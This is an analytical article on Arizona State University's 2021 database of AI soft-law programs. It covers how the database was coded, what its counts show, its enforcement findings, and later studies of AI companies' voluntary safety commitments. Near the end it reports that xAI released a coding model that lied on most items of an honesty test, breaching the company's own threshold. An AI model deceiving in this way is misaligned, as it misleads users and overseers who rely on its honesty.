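# The Arizona State University database of AI soft-law programs (Gutierrez and Marchant, 2021)

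## How the database was built and coded

The Arizona State University database of AI soft-law programs contains 634 documents and initiatives. They set expectations for how people build and use artificial intelligence, but no government directly enforces them. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant published the database in 2021 with a report, *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. It covers 2001 to 2019 and includes company principles, technical standards, professional codes, government strategies and a few voluntary bans. Each document or initiative counts as one "program", whatever its length.

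Gutierrez, who holds a doctorate in policy analysis from the Pardee RAND Graduate School, was then a fellow at the university's Center for Law, Science and Innovation. Marchant, a law professor who had been a geneticist and then a regulatory lawyer in Washington, directed the center.

### Soft law, hard law and the pacing problem

Hard law is legislation and regulation that a government can enforce. The ASU News explainer *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021) adds executive orders, court decisions and local ordinances. Soft law sets substantive expectations too, but governments cannot directly enforce them. In an earlier paper, *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant listed many examples, including private standards, codes of conduct, best practices, certification programs and public-private partnerships. He also included what he and the ethicist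 Wendell Wallach call "process soft law", such as writing ethical rules into a machine's code or having a company's board oversee its AI.

The word "directly" matters in that definition because soft law can be enforced indirectly. A company pays no fine for ignoring a voluntary code, but if it has publicly promised to follow the code, the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue it for deceptive business practices, as Marchant pointed out in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021). American courts can sometimes also treat an industry standard as the standard of care a company owed.

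Soft law can come from any author, and governments issue a good deal of it, although people often take the term to mean industry regulating itself. In the same interview, Gutierrez gave the example of self-driving cars. Fourteen or 15 countries had published guidelines on developing, testing and launching fully autonomous vehicles, covering such things as what firms should report. These government guidelines are soft law because they suggest actions without compelling them.

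Gutierrez and Marchant study soft law because of the "pacing problem", the tendency of government to react more slowly than technology changes. Gutierrez explains that while a new technology needs money and ideas, a statute needs legislators and affected interests to agree and an executive to sign it, and each additional person whose agreement is needed adds time. Marchant traced his interest in soft law to an off-the-record meeting on nanotechnology about fifteen years earlier, where US federal agencies said they could not regulate until they had definitions and measurement methods. They expected that to take ten years and planned to rely on soft law and existing regulation in the meantime. He saw the same pattern in AI. He estimated that even the European Union's newly proposed binding AI rules would take two or three years to come into effect.

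Most of this does not apply to soft law, because any organisation can write a program, amend it the following month and apply it in several countries at once.

The pacing argument explains well why voluntary codes come first, but it isn't evidence for or against their doing any good in the meantime. Gutierrez and Marchant concede this in *How soft law is used in AI governance*, the Brookings article with which they launched the database, where they name the lack of enforcement as soft law's main weakness. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant borrows Churchill's line about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance apart from all the others.

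### The project and its funding

The database is the middle part of a larger project, which Gutierrez describes as a study of soft law past, present and future.

To study past uses of soft law, the center commissioned case studies of earlier technologies and published them in the law journal *Jurimetrics*. They covered nanotechnology, the life sciences, environmental technologies, and information and communications, and showed some successes and many failures. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance* (Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas, 2020) drew the case studies together. Gutierrez concluded from them that programs work when the organisations concerned have some incentive to comply. The team therefore decided to record whether each AI program publicly disclosed any means of implementation or enforcement.

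The part about the future concerns how to design programs that people will trust and follow. The center held a workshop in Washington on 9 January 2020 and another online that October. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) edited the resulting articles into a special issue on AI soft law. Contributors proposed, among other things, that insurers require compliance with standards as a condition of coverage, and that review boards for AI have the authority to compel action.

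The Charles Koch Foundation, an American grant-maker, paid for the work. Arizona State University's *Advancing Soft Law Governance for Artificial Intelligence* lists a grant of $460,000 from 1 September 2019 to 30 June 2022. The university's *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence Phase 2* lists another $430,000 from the foundation for 1 January 2023 to 31 August 2024. The database came out in 2021, so only the first grant can have supported its construction.

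The project's funding and framing give little reason to doubt that a given document exists or that it appeared in 2018. They are a better reason for care with Gutierrez and Marchant's recommendations, and perhaps with borderline decisions about what to count. Johnson (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, one of the special-issue articles, declared that the foundation had no part in designing the study, handling the data, writing the paper or deciding to publish it, but that declaration covers only the article, not the database. The special issue also carried a piece by two staff members of the Charles Koch Institute, who favoured hard law for government use of facial recognition and soft law for commercial use. The university started from the premise that regulation "can hinder innovation and quickly become outdated", and presented the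 whole project as an inquiry into soft law as an alternative.

### Finding the programs

Gutierrez and Marchant call their method a scoping review, a structured search that maps what exists on a subject without grading the quality of each item. This suits a survey of what soft law exists for AI. It also means that a carefully negotiated international standard and a company's one-page statement of values each count as one program in the database.

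To be included, a document had to meet the definition of soft law, deal with the governance or management of an AI method or application, and have been published by its issuer by 31 December 2019. There was no starting date, so the database's span begins in 2001, the year of the oldest program the team found.

The middle test leaves the most room for judgement, and its wording varies between sources. *Soft law 2.0*, an article for the OECD's website on AI policy, requires a program to "address" the governance of AI. The cover sheet of *Procurement in AI Soft Law Governance Programs*, a smaller dataset drawn from the same collection, requires that a program "emphasizes" it. A data-protection guide with two paragraphs on automated decisions, for example, addresses the governance of AI but hardly emphasizes it. The team's decisions on such cases affect the total, so 634 is best read as the number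 of programs that this team found and accepted under its own reading of the tests.

Law students hired with the grant did much of the work, gathering and analysing the data. The cover sheet credits seven key contributors besides the two leaders, including Joshua Abbott, the center's executive director. ASU Law said work on the database took a year and a half.

Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council that the study had "plenty of limitations" and described one, which was language. The team concentrated on programs in English and ran others through Google Translate when it came across them. Missing programs in other languages was probably a bigger problem than mistranslating them, since a machine translation is usually good enough to tell whether a passage concerns privacy or jobs. The team was less likely to find a ministry's guidelines in Korean or Portuguese, with no English summary, than the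 principles of a company in California. So a country's absence from the database is weak evidence that the country had no soft law on AI.

Neither the Brookings article nor *Soft law 2.0* gives the search terms or says how often two coders working separately gave the same passage the same label. The agreement rate hardly matters for facts such as the year of publication, but it matters more for subject labels, because one coder might choose "ethics" where another chooses "discrimination". Readers need that rate before they base an argument on a small difference between two subjects.

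### Coding the programs

The team coded each program at two levels. One level describes the program as a whole, using 14 variables. *Soft law 2.0* reports results for six characteristics of this kind:

| Characteristic | What the coders recorded |
|---|---|
| Year | Year of publication |
| Origin | Country or region, or "international" |
| Issuer | Government, private sector, non-profit, or any combination of them |
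| Type | Recommendation or strategy; principles; standard; professional guideline or code of conduct; partnership; certification or voluntary program; voluntary moratorium or ban |
| Influence | Whether the program is for the issuer alone or also for outsiders |
| Enforcement | Publicly disclosed mechanisms, sorted by kind and by whether they rely on internal or external resources |

The three sectors give seven classes of issuer: each sector alone, each pair, and all three together. The database can therefore distinguish a standard that companies and non-profits wrote together from one that an industry group wrote alone.

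At the other level, coders labelled passages in each program's text with 15 themes, which they divided into 78 sub-themes. The themes include education and the displacement of labour, transparency and explainability, and ethics. The sub-themes include AI literacy, general transparency, and general mentions of discrimination and bias. Together with the 14 variables, the themes and sub-themes make 107 labels. Gutierrez and Marchant write "up to 107" because a program receives only the labels that apply to its text.

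In *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), Gutierrez describes the database as holding all the AI-related text of the 634 programs. Users can therefore read the text behind any label they doubt or want to understand.

Gutierrez and Marchant rank themes by the number of excerpts, meaning passages that carry a given label, and sub-themes by the share of programs in which the label appears at least once. The two methods can give different rankings. Under the first method, a long national strategy with thirty passages on retraining workers would count as much as thirty short codes with one passage each. The second method would count the strategy only once, however many of its passages concerned retraining.

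Gutierrez and Marchant use the OECD AI Principles as a worked example. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of 38 member countries, issued them in 2019. The principles pass all three tests because they set expectations that no government directly enforces, concern the management of AI in general, and appeared before the cut-off. The coders entered the origin as international, since no single country issued them, and the issuer as a multilateral government entity. The database's "government" category therefore includes organisations that states form together as well as national ministries. Under influence, the coders recorded the principles as applying to outsiders as well as the issuer, because the OECD wrote them to shape how all sorts of organisations develop and use AI. They coded Google's AI principles instead as norms for the company's own employees. In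 the text of the OECD principles, the coders found material for 10 of the 15 themes and 18 of the 78 sub-themes.

A short document can touch on two-thirds of the themes. The theme labels help readers find relevant passages, but they indicate only that a subject comes up. A sentence urging companies to publish their source code and one warning them against it would both belong under transparency.

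### Earlier collections of AI principles

Other researchers had already begun to collect such documents for much the same reason: there were suddenly too many to follow. Jessica Fjeld of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) recalled that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set of AI principles every other day, and saved them without knowing how alike they were. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) later compared 36 prominent documents and grouped 47 individual principles into themes. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a scoping review of ethics guidelines worldwide, found 84 documents and drew eleven principles from them. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch kept an online inventory, which listed over 150 frameworks and guidelines by June 2020, according to Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*.

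Gutierrez claimed that nobody before had looked at all types of soft law for AI, which seems fair as a description of the design. The database has separate categories for standards, certification schemes and moratoria, and it codes features that a comparison of principles can leave aside, above all enforcement. But the difference from earlier work is less clear than the claim suggests, because the list that Jobin and colleagues assembled also includes documents that are not sets of principles in the ordinary sense, such as a South Korean government master plan, an Indian discussion paper on national strategy and several research reports. Jobin and colleagues extracted the ethical content from those documents. Gutierrez and Marchant included a wider range of programs and also recorded who issued each one, whom it was for, and what means there were of carrying it out.

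The smaller studies have the advantage of close reading. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents and then examined what the issuers meant by it. Some wanted disclosure of source code, while others wanted disclosure of how a system uses data, what its limitations are, or who is responsible for it. Data-protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while private companies tended to propose technical solutions. A user of the Arizona State database can find differences like these only by reading the excerpts.

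## What the counts show about issuers, places, types and themes

### Dates

Gutierrez and Marchant found only 20 AI soft-law programs from 2001 to 2014, the oldest of them from a government outside the United States. In their Brookings article, they date about 90% of the 634 programs, or roughly 570, to the years 2017 to 2019. That is about 190 a year, compared with one or two a year in the earlier period.

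Thilo Hagendorff, who studies AI ethics at the University of Tübingen, gave a similar date for the change, telling Tech Monitor in 2021 that companies, scientific institutions and governments had begun publishing abstract ethical guidelines five or six years earlier. Gutierrez told the Carnegie Council that he would not be surprised if another 200 programs had appeared in the year and a half since the cut-off.

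The published figures for dates differ slightly. In the Carnegie interview, Gutierrez placed the 90% between 2016 and 2019. *Soft law 2.0* gives "over 94%" for 2015 to 2019, and Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, take a figure of about 95% from the project's own report. Yet if only 20 programs are older than 2015, the rest should make up 97%. Perhaps the coders could not date a dozen or so. That gap hardly matters, but lost web pages might matter more. The team searched between 2019 and 2021, and a code that a trade body posted in 2004 could easily have disappeared by then. Still, lost pages could account for the rise only if the team had missed hundreds of old programs.

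### Types

Gutierrez and Marchant sorted the programs into seven types:

| Type | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or strategy | 344 | 54.3% |
| Principles | 158 | 24.9% |
| Standard | 60 | 9.5% |
| Professional guideline or code of conduct | 23 | 3.6% |
| Partnership | 21 | 3.3% |
| Certification or voluntary program | 16 | 2.5% |
| Voluntary moratorium or ban | 12 | 1.9% |

Recommendations, strategies and principles make up 79% of the total. The largest type is also the broadest, since it combines advice on using AI responsibly with plans for getting ahead in it. In The Regulatory Review, Gutierrez quotes a Korean statement meant to "enable businesses to establish early dominance in intelligent IT ecosystems". The statement meets the definition of soft law, but few people would call it a safeguard, so counting all 634 programs as attempts to restrain AI overstates the number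 of such attempts.

The database contains 158 sets of principles, nearly twice as many documents as Jobin and colleagues collected in their review. About half of the 60 standards concern autonomous vehicles, according to Hadfield and Clark, which leaves about 30 for all other uses of AI.

Marchant told the Carnegie Council that standards bodies had only recently taken up this kind of work. Their older standards covered technical matters such as whether one device would plug into another. When nanotechnology arrived and regulators were slow to act, these bodies began writing standards for managing its risks and became what he called "quasi-regulators".

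### Issuers

Government bodies acting alone issued 36% of the programs. Alliances of government, companies and non-profits issued another 21%, and alliances of companies and non-profits issued 12%. The remaining 31% came from companies alone, non-profits alone, and government working with either companies or non-profits.

The size of the government share surprised Gutierrez and Marchant. Gutierrez said governments use soft law either to warn that binding law is coming or to tell organisations what is expected of them. He found examples at every level, from national ministries to city government.

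Government alone issued 36% of the programs, more than any other single issuer. Marchant describes this as "a plurality of cases". Government also belonged to the three-sector alliances that issued another 21%, so it took part in at least 57% of the programs.

Gutierrez and Marchant give government's share of the programs as "approximately one-third" in *Soft law 2.0*, 36% in the Brookings article and "40-something percent" in the Carnegie interview. The first two are probably the same figure rounded differently. The third is harder to reconcile with them, but Gutierrez may have been speaking from memory or including programs that government issued with one partner. The 36% figure is the most precise and the best one to quote.

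### The United States, Europe and international bodies

The programs come from 64 countries and regions, by ASU Law's count, but about 54% originate in the United States, in Europe or with international bodies. Entities in East Asia and the Pacific also appear often, while those in Sub-Saharan Africa (Kenya and Mauritius) and South Asia (India) appear least.

For the three largest origins, *Soft law 2.0* breaks the issuers down by percentage. It gives no totals, but the percentages imply them. The smallest American figure is 0.61%, which is one program in 163, and with a total of 163 the other six American percentages also come out as whole programs. The same reasoning gives 105 for international bodies and 70 for Europe. Together these make 338 programs, or 53% of the database, close to the stated 54%. The numbers of programs in this table are therefore inferred:

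| Issuer | United States | International | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government alone | 24% (39) | 25% (26) | 51% (36) |
| Private sector alone | 23% (38) | 1% (1) | 1% (1) |
| Non-profits alone | 12% (20) | 8% (8) | 6% (4) |
| Non-profits and private sector | 21% (35) | 10% (11) | 11% (8) |
| Government and non-profits | 9% (15) | 2% (2) | 13% (9) |
| Government and private sector | 1% (1) | 4% (4) | 0% (0) |
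| All three sectors | 9% (15) | 50% (53) | 17% (12) |
| Implied total | 163 | 105 | 70 |

No sector dominates in the United States. Gutierrez described the split as "20-something percent for each sector", though non-profits issued only 12% of the programs alone. When programs issued through alliances are included, non-profits took part in 52% of the American programs, compared with 55% for companies and 43% for government.

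In Europe, government alone issued 51% of the programs. Alliances between government and non-profits issued another 13%, and alliances of all three sectors issued 17%, so government had some involvement in 81%. The private sector alone issued only one European program.

Gutierrez attributes the contrast to political philosophy. He told the Carnegie Council that Europe leans towards the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a possible harm before it is fully proven. The United States is more hands-off and has few federal statutes on matters such as data privacy. Marchant added that proposals to let industry govern AI meet strong resistance in Europe on grounds of democratic legitimacy.

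The counts do not test this interpretation. A precautionary government might equally skip voluntary guidance and write binding law.

Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is how the coders recorded places. Neither the Brookings article nor *Soft law 2.0* defines "Europe", but the Brookings article lists the United Kingdom and Europe as separate origins. One private-sector program is also implausibly few for a whole continent. Gutierrez and Marchant cite the guidelines of Deutsche Telekom, the German telecommunications company, which would account for that one program by themselves. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) mentions two other European companies, SAP and Telefónica, among the issuers in Jobin and colleagues' earlier collection.

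"Europe" in this table probably means the European Union and other continent-wide bodies, and German or French programs are counted under Germany or France. If so, the table compares a country, including all its companies and charities, with institutions that governments largely created. One would expect government to lead there whatever Europeans think about precaution. Government also took part in 81% of the international programs, which fits this reading. A fairer comparison would first add up the programs of every European country.

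The implied totals also allow a rough estimate for the rest of the world. If government alone issued 36% of the whole database, it issued about 228 programs, and the three columns account for 101 of them. The other 127 or so are about 43% of the 296 programs from everywhere else. These figures suggest that government leadership is fairly ordinary and that the United States, at 24%, is unusual.

### Whom the programs address

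Gutierrez and Marchant found that 82% of the programs aim to affect people outside the organisation that issued them, usually along with those inside it. The other 18%, or about 114 programs, are meant only for the issuer. Google's AI principles and Deutsche Telekom's guidelines are in this group, although they also let the public know what to expect of each company.

The 82% is the share of programs intended to influence outsiders, whether or not they succeed. A think tank's recommendations for all AI developers count even if no developer reads them. Google can give its own staff instructions, so a program in the smaller group, aimed at the issuer's own staff, may well change more behaviour than one aimed at outsiders.

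The database also misses any internal codes that companies keep private, whereas an organisation that wants to guide others has to publish its program. The true share of internal programs is therefore probably higher than 18%.

### Themes

The theme of education and the displacement of labour has the most excerpts (815), followed by transparency and explainability, then ethics. Among the sub-themes, general transparency is the most common, appearing in 43% of programs, or about 273. General mentions of discrimination and bias come second and AI literacy third.

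Transparency and education thus swap places between the theme and sub-theme lists. One reason is that the theme list counts passages and the sub-theme list counts programs, so long strategies that repeatedly discuss schools and jobs count for more in the theme list. The word "procurement", for example, occurs 84 times in the database but in only 44 programs.

The other reason is that passages on education and work may be spread over many sub-themes, such as literacy, retraining and job losses, so the theme can rank first among themes without any of its sub-themes ranking first among sub-themes.

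Labour is prominent in the database, whereas Hagendorff told Tech Monitor that AI guidelines often severely neglect it, and his own review of 21 ethics guidelines had found little attention to technological unemployment. The two findings are compatible, since Hagendorff read prominent statements of ethics, while more than half of the Arizona State database consists of recommendations and strategies, in which governments naturally discuss schools and jobs. The labour theme is also broad enough that a plan to train more AI engineers and a warning about mass unemployment can both add to the 815. The figure is therefore poor evidence that issuers worried about lost jobs more than about anything else.

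Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 86% of their documents, but the 43% in this database is not directly comparable because it covers only the sub-theme of general transparency. The share of programs that touch on any part of the theme is at least 43% and could be much higher. The two collections also differ, and a technical standard for self-driving cars has less reason to discuss transparency than a statement of ethical principles does.

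### What a count of documents can bear

The figures are most reliable for broad patterns such as the late surge, the dominance of recommendations and principles, and the large role of governments. They are less reliable for comparing countries because the team searched mainly in English, which favours American, British and international issuers and probably inflates their combined share. Kenya, Mauritius and India, the only countries Gutierrez and Marchant name from the two least represented regions, all publish official documents in English, so language may explain part of the geographic pattern.

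Other collections have similar gaps. Corrêa and colleagues point out that Jobin and colleagues' sample included no Latin American country. Their own search, in five languages, found 200 documents from 37 countries. The Arizona State database covers more places than either, so it is still the better guide to where soft law exists, as long as the number of programs per country isn't treated as a score.

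Half of the international programs come from alliances of all three sectors, including standards bodies and professional associations. The alliance label shows that each sector took part but not how much say it had. Marchant told the Carnegie Council that people from developing countries, academics and non-profit groups often could not afford to attend in-person standards meetings. Hadfield and Clark object to relying heavily on industry standards because many of the choices involved are about values, and the private bodies that make them do not answer to voters.

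Some soft law never appears in a document that a researcher could count. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, note that insurance is absent from the database. Yet an insurer that raises a premium, or refuses cover until a company tests its system, is using soft law. Insurers did this for nanotechnology while regulators were still working on definitions.

The totals also depend heavily on what a researcher chooses to count, and when. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a dataset, compiled in 2024 by Marchant and another researcher, Faveri, that lists more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards organisations. That is over twenty times the 60 in the earlier database. Standards bodies issued many standards in the intervening years, but a search devoted to standards would also find many that a general search for AI governance would miss or exclude.

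The database contains no statutes or regulations to compare with its 634 programs. In their Brookings article, Gutierrez and Marchant call soft law the most common form of AI governance, which is very likely true by number of documents. But one binding law can govern every company in a country, including those that have never adopted a voluntary code.

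## What the programs say about enforcement

No government directly enforces soft law, so Gutierrez and Marchant checked whether each program offered another way to make people follow it. Their Brookings article reports that about 30% of the 634 programs publicly mention a means of carrying out or enforcing their terms. Gutierrez gave the figure as 31% in the Carnegie Council interview, and Marchant later wrote that about two-thirds of the programs had no public mechanism. These are probably the same result rounded differently. The first two figures amount to roughly 190 to 197 programs.

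### What the 30% measures

Suppose a company's AI code says an ethics committee will review new products. The coders would record an enforcement mechanism, but they could not tell from the text whether the company ever set up the committee, or whether it ever met or stopped a product. If another company had a strict and active committee that was not mentioned in its code, the coders would record nothing.

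Gutierrez told the interviewer that some programs may have mechanisms the team never saw "because nobody bothered to publish". Marchant added that the mechanisms the team found varied in effectiveness. The share of programs with a mechanism is therefore probably higher than 30%, though the share with one that changes what anyone does is almost certainly lower.

Some programs also have little to enforce. More than half of the database consists of recommendations and strategies, and a think tank that advises governments on AI, for example, has no one to sanction. Enforcement is probably much more common among the 60 standards and the 16 certification or voluntary programs, but the Brookings article gives only the overall share, without the breakdown by type needed to confirm this.

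Some programs aimed beyond the issuing organization also have enforcement mechanisms. About 114 programs apply only to the organization that issued them. Even if all of those had a mechanism, at least 76 of the others must have one too.

### Levers and roles

Gutierrez and Marchant sorted the mechanisms into a grid. An internal mechanism uses the organisation's own resources, while an external one brings in independent third parties. A lever is an action, such as training staff, and a role is a person or group who sees that the action happens. *Soft law 2.0* lists these mechanisms:

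| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Levers | Staff training, procedures, commitments, indicators, a budget | Third-party verification, leverage over others |
| Roles | Champions, units, committees, commitment from top executives | Committees |

"Commitments" here are promises with public consequences. Indicators measure whether the program is succeeding, and Gutierrez meant indicators whose results have repercussions throughout a company. Leverage means using influence over third parties, such as suppliers. A champion is one person who takes up the issue, and a unit is a permanent part of the organisation that works on it. A committee can be internal or external and can advise or supervise.

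The distinction between levers and roles is inconsistent. *Soft law 2.0* lists committees as roles, but the Brookings article gives them as an example of a lever, and in the interview Gutierrez described both committees and champions as levers. This would be a problem for anyone counting the programs in each cell of the grid, but it matters less to someone using the grid as a checklist to draft a program. In *Transitioning From Ideas to Action*, his article on enforcement in the database, Gutierrez (2021) likewise set out to identify the range of options open to organisations.

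The grid also leaves out how much power a role carries. A committee whose advice executives can ignore would belong in the same cell as one whose advice they must follow. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override this group.

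### Why organisations comply

In Gutierrez's view, an organisation creates enforcement mechanisms only once it believes that enforcing a program is in its own interest. The evidence comes from the *Jurimetrics* case studies of earlier technologies, which Gutierrez and colleagues summarised. In the interview, Gutierrez named three incentives behind the programs that had worked.

Governments issue soft law to state what they expect. One reason organisations follow it is that they believe binding rules will come if they don't.

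Another incentive is the chance to avoid regulation altogether. Video-game publishers created the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which labels games by content, so that Congress would not impose its own labels. Marchant thinks standards for self-driving cars could work the same way, because formal rules might cost manufacturers more.

The remaining incentive is direct self-interest. A program may improve a company's reputation or help protect it in court.

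Marchant said that where these incentives were missing, companies in the case studies ignored programs they had publicly said they would follow. Programs also did better when chief executives backed them.

This account is plausible, but two of the three incentives depend on companies believing that a law is coming, and the main argument for soft law is that laws take so long (the pacing problem). In Marchant's example, nanotechnology, the United States still had no law specific to the field about 15 years after he first heard people insist that only hard law could govern it. A company that had expected this would have had little to fear from Congress if it ignored voluntary guidance.

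Marchant acknowledges that self-interest has limits too. Companies readily follow a standard that makes their products work with everyone else's, but they have much less reason to follow a guideline that costs them money. His AI example is a guideline against deploying ways to manipulate people. The programs that matter most for safety are likely to cost companies money as well.

The case studies also explain successes and failures after the fact. They are good evidence that incentives matter, but a drafter cannot learn from them how strong an incentive has to be.

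### Soft Law 2.0

Gutierrez and Marchant propose that issuers build incentives and mechanisms into every program from the start. They call this "Soft Law 2.0", which is also the title of their longer article on the idea, published in the *Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology* in 2023. In a paper on AI soft law that predates the database, Marchant argued that insurers and other bodies could partly make up for the lack of government enforcement.

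Most of the proposal relies on finding someone who controls something the organisation needs. Marchant's favourite example is stem-cell research, where scientists must follow agreed soft-law guidelines to publish in leading journals. Funders can attach similar conditions to grants and loans. Insurers can refuse to cover a company's liability, as they did with nanotechnology.

Companies can also put pressure on each other. As a regulatory lawyer, Marchant saw companies that worried about misuse of their products start to enforce soft law through their supply chains. He suggested that AI developers could make similar demands of their users. Professional bodies could also apply pressure. In their editorial for the special issue on AI soft law, Gutierrez and colleagues describe law professor Daniel Linna's proposal that the American Bar Association write norms for lawyers that would push lawyers'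 suppliers to improve AI tools.

Certification works through reputation, since an independent body checks a company's conduct and customers can see the result. A company that breaks a public promise or falls below an accepted industry standard can face action under consumer-protection law or in the courts.

Some of these routes fit AI much better than others. Journals have leverage over scientists, who need to publish, but a company selling access to a chatbot doesn't need to. Insurance looks more promising, as long as the company wants coverage and insurers can judge the risk. The consumer-protection route applies only to promises a company has made, so cautious lawyers have a reason to make fewer or vaguer promises.

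Marchant found that two features made soft law more effective: credible indirect enforcement and legitimacy. For legitimacy, he wants non-profits and think tanks to have an equal say in writing programs, so that a company does not simply announce its own ethics. Companies would still face too many programs, and he asked how a firm was supposed to choose which of the 600-odd in the database to follow.

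*Soft law 2.0* says that finding the best combination of incentives and mechanisms will take more experiments and research. Soft Law 2.0 is still a design, with some encouraging precedents from other fields.

### Ethics washing and delay

Ethics washing means publishing ethical commitments to improve one's reputation without acting on them. Wendell Wallach, who had worked with Marchant before, raised this concern in the Carnegie Council interview. He asked whether companies might use soft law, or the illusion of it, to thwart effective regulation. He also asked why European policy planners dismissed soft law so quickly, and what new mechanisms or incentives might strengthen it.

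Marchant said that companies "absolutely" could misuse soft law. He had seen ethics washing in earlier technologies and saw it again in AI, where a company could publish good principles, call itself responsible and carry on as before. He described a crisis in soft law, with too many principles and too little implementation, and proposed requiring more than principles. The editorial urges organisations not to spend resources on programs that nobody intends to enforce.

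He thought critics in Europe mistook soft law for industry self-regulation. The European Union's own proposed AI rules included codes of conduct for lower-risk uses.

This only partly answers the charge of ethics washing, because a company willing to publish empty principles can also announce an enforcement mechanism for show, such as an ethics committee with no power.

The worry about delay is harder to answer. Law professor Ryan Calo titled his contribution to Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law". A carousel moves constantly but goes nowhere, and the image suits a field that produced about 190 programs a year from 2017 to 2019, most of them without a public enforcement mechanism.

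Game ratings, which Gutierrez counts as a success, also illustrate the problem. Publishers adopted them to avoid legislation from Congress, as Wallach feared AI companies would. Whether that was a good outcome depends on whether the ratings protect children as well as a law would have, which their adoption doesn't show.

Marchant replies that hard law would be slow in any case, and that soft law often leads to it. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the London legal research institute BIICL, makes a similar case. It describes soft law as a "living laboratory" where people can try out ideas such as audits and risk assessments before legislators adopt them.

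Later events give this reply some support. Several AI companies voluntarily wrote safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. California then passed a law, SB 53, that requires large developers to publish such frameworks. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework.

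But the companies still write the rules that the law holds them to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a detailed voluntary policy, but just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate, less detailed document to comply with the law. Gallagher describes this in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Penalizing a company for breaking its own promises can evidently lead it to make fewer of them.

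### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Gutierrez and Marchant recorded what issuers wrote but did not check whether they acted on it. Other researchers have since begun to compare the voluntary promises of a few AI companies with their conduct.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison. In 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from 15 companies, including commitments to test models before release, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Apple signed in 2024. Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator.

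The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Scores also varied greatly between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
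| Information sharing | 53% |
| Testing models by simulated attack | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top figure overstates how well the companies did, because those that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the highest.

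Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. This commitment has the lowest average score on either of the figures Wang and colleagues give, 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir, a data-analysis company, is in their list of companies with no points but has full marks in their detailed scores.

Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them before the group discussed the rest. This is only moderate agreement, because two people guessing yes or no at the same rates as the researchers would agree about half the time. Much of the disagreement was about the commitments, which call on companies to do things like "protect children" without defining what would count.

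A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because only one of the eight requires public reporting and a company may have good reason not to disclose its security measures. The Arizona State figure has the same weakness, since undisclosed action can look like inaction. A high score does not show that the commitment made a difference, because the company may already have been doing the same things. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state precise goals, fit each company's role in the industry and require companies to publish evidence of what they have done.

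Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish something. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies pledged to publish safety frameworks and to withhold any model whose risks they could not keep below their own limits. Eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

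Publishing a framework may not commit a company to much. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, compared 12 company frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on 65 weighted criteria ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept its commitment.

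This work is the closest to Gutierrez and Marchant's, since it also assesses documents rather than conduct. It goes further by grading their contents. For example, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

It is easier to tell whether companies use their enforcement mechanisms when following the rules would go against their interests. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, and no outside body had the authority to rule on that claim.

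The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to unilaterally pause development if their models approached specified dangers. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

The grades warrant caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The French developer Mistral, which received an F, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

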